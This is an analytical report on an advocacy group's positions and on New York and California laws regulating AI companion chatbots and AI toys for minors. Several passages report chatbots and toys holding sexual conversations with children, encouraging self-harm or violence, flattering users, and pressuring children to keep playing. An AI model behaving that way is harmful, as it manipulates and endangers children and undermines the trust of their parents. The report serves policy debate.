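The worry about being left behind seems easier to answer. A speaker at the Brookings panel said a global task force on AI in schools had found benefits when AI is used narrowly and deliberately, often by teachers, for example in assistive technology for children with learning differences. The task force was concerned that children's direct use of chatbots and companions was overshadowing those benefits. If that is right, a child can get much of the educational value of AI at school without having an AI companion.

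The research gives lawmakers good reason to want safeguards tested before children rely on them. It does not show that companion chatbots harm the typical teenager who uses one, and MAMA would have a stronger case if it argued that the products are unreliable and left out the comparison with a mental health emergency.

### The call to ban AI toys

MAMA goes further on AI toys than it did in its Maryland testimony. An AI toy is a doll, stuffed animal or robot that uses a language model to talk with a child. In January 2026, MAMA and many others signed a letter to toy companies published by Fairplay (2026). It took a more prominent role around the start of the 2026 school year, when it issued a joint warning with Public Citizen and the child-safety group Heat Initiative. In the press release, Public Citizen's *AI is not a Toy*, Scelfo said that parents were speaking out about AI toys "to demand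 that they be banned".

The groups' best argument is based on the AI companies' own age limits. Most of the models in these toys come from companies that do not let children under 13 use their platforms, but toy developers can pay for access and put the same models into products for much younger children. Fairplay's *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) names Curio and Loona as toy makers already using OpenAI's technology, and notes that Mattel had partnered with OpenAI on future toys. A toy maker can add its own filters, but then the child's safety depends on how good they are.

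According to Public Citizen, testers found AI toys that would hold detailed sexual conversations or explain how to get at dangerous household objects. Michigan Public reports that the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, had already warned about AI toys in its annual "Trouble in Toyland" report in November 2025.

Other complaints concern how the toys hold a child's attention. Some toys express disappointment when the child leaves. Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal wrote in a December 2025 letter to toy makers that toys often try to keep a conversation going after a child wants to stop, and that some offer daily bonuses for playing (quoted in Office of Senator Blackburn, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Press Toy Makers on AI-Powered Toys*, 2025). Fairplay's Rachel Franz told NewsNation that young children naturally trust friendly characters and seek relationships with them,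 which could make the harms already seen in older children worse.

As with chatbots, the tests show what some toys can do but don't measure their effects on children. In the joint press release, the psychologist Mitch Prinstein said that human interaction in the first years of life is critical for language, the brain and general wellbeing, and that "we are not ready" to let children spend time with AI that they would otherwise have spent with a caring adult. This is a good reason to worry about a toy that replaces a parent's attention, but it less clearly applies to one that replaces half an hour of television.

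Fairplay says toy sellers market AI toys as educational, safe and healthy alternatives to screen time. In a March 2026 letter to the FTC, lawmakers complained of a lack of evidence for the educational claims and urged the agency to use its existing powers against unfair or deceptive practices (Office of Senator Duckworth, 2026).

### How a ban differs from safeguards

Under a law like HB1250, a company may sell its chatbot as long as it gives warnings, runs tests and pays for the injuries it causes. Much of the protection comes from the threat of a lawsuit, which someone can bring only after being hurt and which requires proof that the product was responsible. A ban stops the sale beforehand, without requiring proof of harm in a particular case. For toys, it also avoids most of the difficulty of checking ages, because the product is made for children.

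A ban also removes good toys, and it takes away a company's reason to build a safer one unless the law says what would end the ban. A moratorium is a compromise that halts sales for a limited time so regulators can write standards. California's SB 867, which would impose one on companion chatbots in toys, passed the state Senate in 2026, according to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*. In Congress, Blake Moore introduced a bill to ban making, importing, selling or distributing any children's toy that contains a chatbot, according to his office's *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2026). MAMA is not known to have endorsed either bill.

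The people quoted in the joint press release give different reasons for acting. Public Citizen has drafted a model bill that prohibits all AI toys. Lennon Torres of Heat Initiative said that standards need to exist before AI in toys reaches children's bedrooms, which implies that some AI toys could be acceptable. Megan Garcia objected to toys that "seek to replace the parent-child relationship", a problem that content filters would not fix.

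Scelfo's position seems closest to Torres's. She asked for a ban, but one reason she gave was that basic safeguards had "yet to be established", so she might accept AI toys once those safeguards existed. She ended by warning that waiting for more children and families to suffer would be "a huge mistake" and a dereliction of lawmakers' duty. Mitchell had ended her Maryland testimony with almost the same sentence, though the bill she supported would have let every chatbot stay on the market.

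## The companion chatbot bills in New York and California

New York and California each enacted a law on chatbots and minors that MAMA had publicly supported, while both Maryland bills died in 2026. MAMA is not known to have written any part of either law. In New York, its Harlem chapter took part in an event that Common Sense Media organised, and in California, legislative staff listed MAMA among a bill's supporters.

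### New York's first companion law

New York has regulated AI companions since 5 November 2025. Governor Hochul established the rules through the state budget as Article 47 of the General Business Law, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*. A company must look for signs that a user is thinking about suicide or self-harm and promptly refer that person to a crisis service. It must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025).

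These duties apply regardless of the user's age and do not restrict simulated relationships. A company can offer a 15-year-old a simulated boyfriend as long as it sends the reminders and has a crisis protocol.

### The features New York has banned for minors

Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced a much stricter bill, S9051, in January 2026, and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the matching Assembly bill, A10379. They developed it with Attorney General Letitia James and Common Sense Media. It becomes enforceable on 1 January 2027.

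The final text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), applies to any "covered AI companion", meaning any generative AI system that people use in ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. This includes general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies' internal tools are exempt. Customer service bots and tools for research or technical help are exempt only if they can't talk about anything else.

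The law lists twelve features that a company may not offer to minors. Most of them are the parts from which developers build a companion. The chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions, even as a fictional character
- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- present its output as personal opinion, or make emotional appeals
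- flatter the user
- ask about the user's feelings beyond responding to what the user has written
- use health information or other personal matters that the user shared more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session
- deceive minors about being a machine without feelings
- put keeping the user engaged above its own safety guardrails

Three more features concern harmful content: promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help; and producing sexually explicit material. The last category covers any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, which the attorney general may add by regulation.

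A chatbot without these features can still explain algebra, but it can hardly be a companion. The law thus comes close to what MAMA and its co-signatories first demanded of Meta in May 2025, that minors have no AI companions.

A company may provide the banned features only after it has used an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor, so a user of unknown age gets the restricted version. Without this requirement, companies would have an incentive not to ask users their age, because the law defines a "covered minor" as someone the company actually knows to be under 18.

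Until the attorney general's rules on age assurance take effect, a company must use a reasonable method that is hard to get around. It can take a user's word only when the user claims to be a minor. It must offer more than one method, and at least one must work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information immediately afterwards, unless another law requires the company to keep it.

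Only the attorney general can enforce the law. She can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, restitution and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Families can submit complaints through a website, but they cannot sue under the law. The Maryland bill that MAMA supported would have given them that right.

### How the New York bill changed

Legislators tightened some parts of the bill and loosened others. Version A, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), used the term "advanced chatbots". Version B replaced that term but kept its definition, so the change did not narrow the bill to companion apps.

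Version B added most of the age assurance rules, including the ban on accepting a user's claim to be an adult, and the exemption for research and technical tools. It also removed developers from the list of responsible parties, leaving the operators who provide a chatbot to users and the people who control an operator's compliance.

Version A also barred chatbots from promoting or facilitating "substantial physical harm to others", but version B dropped this. That change is harder to explain, because the Texas families had accused Character.AI's chatbots of encouraging violence, among other things.

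Version A would have taken effect 180 days after becoming law, in late April 2027. Version B set a fixed date, which left companies 65 days to prepare after Hochul signed the bill.

### MAMA's part in New York

On 10 March 2026, lawmakers and advocates called for the state budget to include the chatbot bill and a bill limiting how strangers can contact minors on gaming platforms. The New York State Senate's *NY Lawmakers and Common Sense Media Demand Passage of Online Protections* (2026) lists MAMA among the groups taking part and quotes Muna Heaven of its Harlem chapter, though it gets the group's name wrong. Heaven said that for parents, children's safety online is "anything but a game". Her remark could refer to either bill but sounds more like the one about gaming.

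Mary Rodee, who had spoken as a MAMA member at the 2024 rally, also praised both bills. The release identifies her only as a survivor parent, so her remarks can't count as MAMA's position. MAMA's 2024 allies, Gounardes and Rozic, were there too. Both were sponsoring the gaming bill, and Gounardes was also co-sponsoring the chatbot bill.

The chatbot bill ended up passing on its own. The Senate approved it unanimously on 4 June, according to Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids*, and the Assembly did the same the next day, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Hochul signed it on 28 October, during her re-election campaign. Levy's (2026) *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* quotes the head of Common Sense Media calling it the strongest children's AI safety bill in the country,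 though his organisation had helped develop it. MAMA is not known to have commented on the signing.

MAMA publicly supported the campaign, but nothing suggests that it shaped the text or that the bill would have failed without it.

### California's two bills of 2025

California's legislature sent Governor Gavin Newsom two bills on companion chatbots in 2025. On the same day in October, Newsom signed Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 and vetoed Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064. MAMA is not known to have taken a position on either bill.

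SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026). They must also disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is human. When they know that a user is a minor, they must always make this disclosure and remind the minor every three hours to take a break. They must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

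AB 1064 would have kept minors from using any companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or violence or having sexually explicit conversations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

The bills were compatible, and Common Sense Media supported both while they were in committee. It sponsored AB 1064, the only one of the two that fit its view that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. SB 243 lets a company keep offering AI companions to minors as long as it makes the required disclosures.

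### SB 1119

In his veto message, Newsom promised to work on another bill in 2026. Common Sense Media then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbot rules. Other child safety groups objected to both the measure and the process, and Children Now wrote that the measure had "numerous loopholes". The two sponsors halted the effort, and Padilla's SB 1119 built on their framework.

In April 2026 the California Senate Judiciary Committee named only three supporters of SB 1119: the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, Encode AI and MAMA. The Assembly committee named MAMA again in July and summarised the supporters' shared argument that the bill would enact essential protections for children. No separate argument by MAMA is known.

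Other child advocates wanted a stronger bill. The Children's Advocacy Institute opposed the bill in April and by July would support it only if it was amended. The institute and a group called Parent Collective wanted it to include parts of New York's bill, and a teachers' union wanted a clear ban on simulating friendship or affection with children. Committee staff suggested that Padilla consider aligning the bill with New York's. MAMA, which had joined the New York campaign in March, is not known to have asked for this.

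The June version of SB 1119 relied heavily on default settings that only a parent could change. A child could spend up to an hour on one conversation and two hours a day overall, and the chatbot would not remember earlier conversations unless a parent agreed. The chatbot could not claim to be sentient, conscious or human, or suggest that the child needed to return frequently. This version also banned targeted advertising based on children's data, one of the practices that MAMA and other groups had asked the FTC to stop at Meta.

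Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family blames ChatGPT for his death by suicide. It imposes time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*. Companies must also assess the risks to children every year and submit to independent audits, whose reports stay confidential, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119*. Unlike New York's law, the California law lets a child or parent sue.

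### One conversation under four measures

Suppose a 15-year-old talks every evening with a chatbot that plays her boyfriend. One night it tells her that it missed her.

New York's 2025 law allows a company to let a user continue a relationship with a chatbot boyfriend. The company must remind her that the boyfriend is software and refer her to a crisis service if she mentions wanting to die.

From January 2027, S9051 requires companies to block certain chatbot messages unless they have established that the user is an adult. A user's own claim to be 19 is not enough. The chatbot cannot say "I missed you," which suggests a human emotion and a personal relationship and is probably also an emotional appeal. It also cannot ask about an exam the user mentioned the day before, because that uses personal information from an earlier session. It can still help with homework.

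California's SB 243 allows companion chatbots to carry on romances with minors. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to AI and remind them every three hours to take a break. A minor could chat for two hours every night without ever getting a break reminder. The law's rules on sexual content cover images and direct encouragement to engage in sexual conduct, which seems to leave out some written role-play.

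AB 1064 would have put more weight on what the chatbot could say than on what it had said to her. The Assembly committee mentions sexually explicit conversation among the harms, but not romance. If the company could foresee that its chatbot might move from romance to sexually explicit conversation, it could not have offered her the chatbot at all, even if every message so far had been innocent. The *Wall Street Journal*'s testers had shown that Meta's bots made this shift with users who said they were minors.

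### Would such laws ban chatbots for minors altogether?

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he thought it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. His worry was reasonable, because a developer can make sexual replies rare but can't easily show that one was unforeseeable. California's definition of a companion chatbot can also include general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A cautious company might have excluded everyone under 18, including teenagers who only wanted help with chemistry.

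A supporter of AB 1064 could reply that the word "foreseeably" limited the bill to predictable failures, and that a company that expects its product to discuss sex with children should not offer it to them. This argument is convincing for an app built around romantic characters, but less so for a general assistant that fails once in a million conversations.

New York's approach partly avoids the problem, because a company can remove the persona and memory and keep the rest of the product. But the law covers features that generate a banned output "at any point" in an interaction. If a single flattering reply can cost $25,000, some companies may still exclude minors.

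### Is New York's law too broad?

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told Levy that several of New York's categories are broadly worded or undefined. She questioned where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. Bores said that technology and business groups had strongly opposed the bill.

The law seems to forbid some harmless outputs. A chatbot could not play Abraham Lincoln in a history lesson, because Lincoln was human. It might break the law by telling a student that it prefers her second draft.

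The limit on memory could make a chatbot less safe. If a boy says on Monday that he is thinking about suicide, the chatbot would not be allowed to use this on Tuesday to answer him more carefully. It would have to recognise the danger again from what he writes that day.

The Assembly committee cites a 2026 study in *Science* as a reason to restrict flattery. In the study, AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did, and a single conversation with a flattering chatbot made participants less willing to repair a conflict. The June version of SB 1119 was narrower, barring only "excessively sycophantic" replies, those that validate a user mainly to increase engagement and are likely to impair the user's judgment. That would allow ordinary encouragement, but violations would be harder for a prosecutor to prove. New York's attorney general can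 reduce the uncertainty through regulations.

Restricting what a chatbot may say also raises a free speech question, which the Florida court did not finally settle in Garcia's case. The California committee's staff argued that AI operating on its own has no First Amendment protection. They added that SB 1119 mostly targets content that an adult would probably face legal liability for saying to a child. The second argument gives little support to New York's law, which also restricts opinions and compliments.

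### Age checks and privacy

A company can't treat minors differently without finding out which users are minors, so adults have to go through the checks too. Many people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and they may not want the company to have their face or passport as well. In New York, an adult who refuses every check will get the version meant for children.

New York's rules on deletion and alternative methods address part of this objection, but the alternative to government identification doesn't have to be anonymous. A company could apparently comply by offering a face scan as the alternative to a passport check.

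California has a less intrusive system. From 2027, a parent who sets up a child's phone or computer can enter the child's age, and the device will send apps an age bracket, such as 13 to 16, without identifying the child. Developers must treat this signal as the main indicator of age. It reveals much less than a passport, but it depends on parents setting up the device correctly, so a teenager who gets her father's old phone may still be classed as an adult.

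### Industry lobbying

The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group that supported New York's bill, said large technology companies had "killed or gutted" chatbot safety bills "in state after state" that year. This claim is hard to verify, as in the case of Maryland's HB952, which died after a trade group turned against it.

In California the industry mostly tried to change SB 1119. A coalition of trade associations opposed the bill unless it was amended, but called it "an important step in the right direction" in CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026). By July the coalition's main complaint was that the requirements were too prescriptive and burdensome. TechNet, another trade group, objected to the overlap with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network warned about costs for startups. The bill nonetheless passed the Senate 39 to 0 and cleared its last Assembly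 committee 11 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119*.

MAMA and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, both supported SB 1119, which lets minors keep using companion chatbots within limits. OpenAI said that it combined strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools". The company had reason to be comfortable with the law, which built on its own ballot proposal. Its support doesn't show that the law is weak, since a company may prefer rules that its competitors also have to follow.
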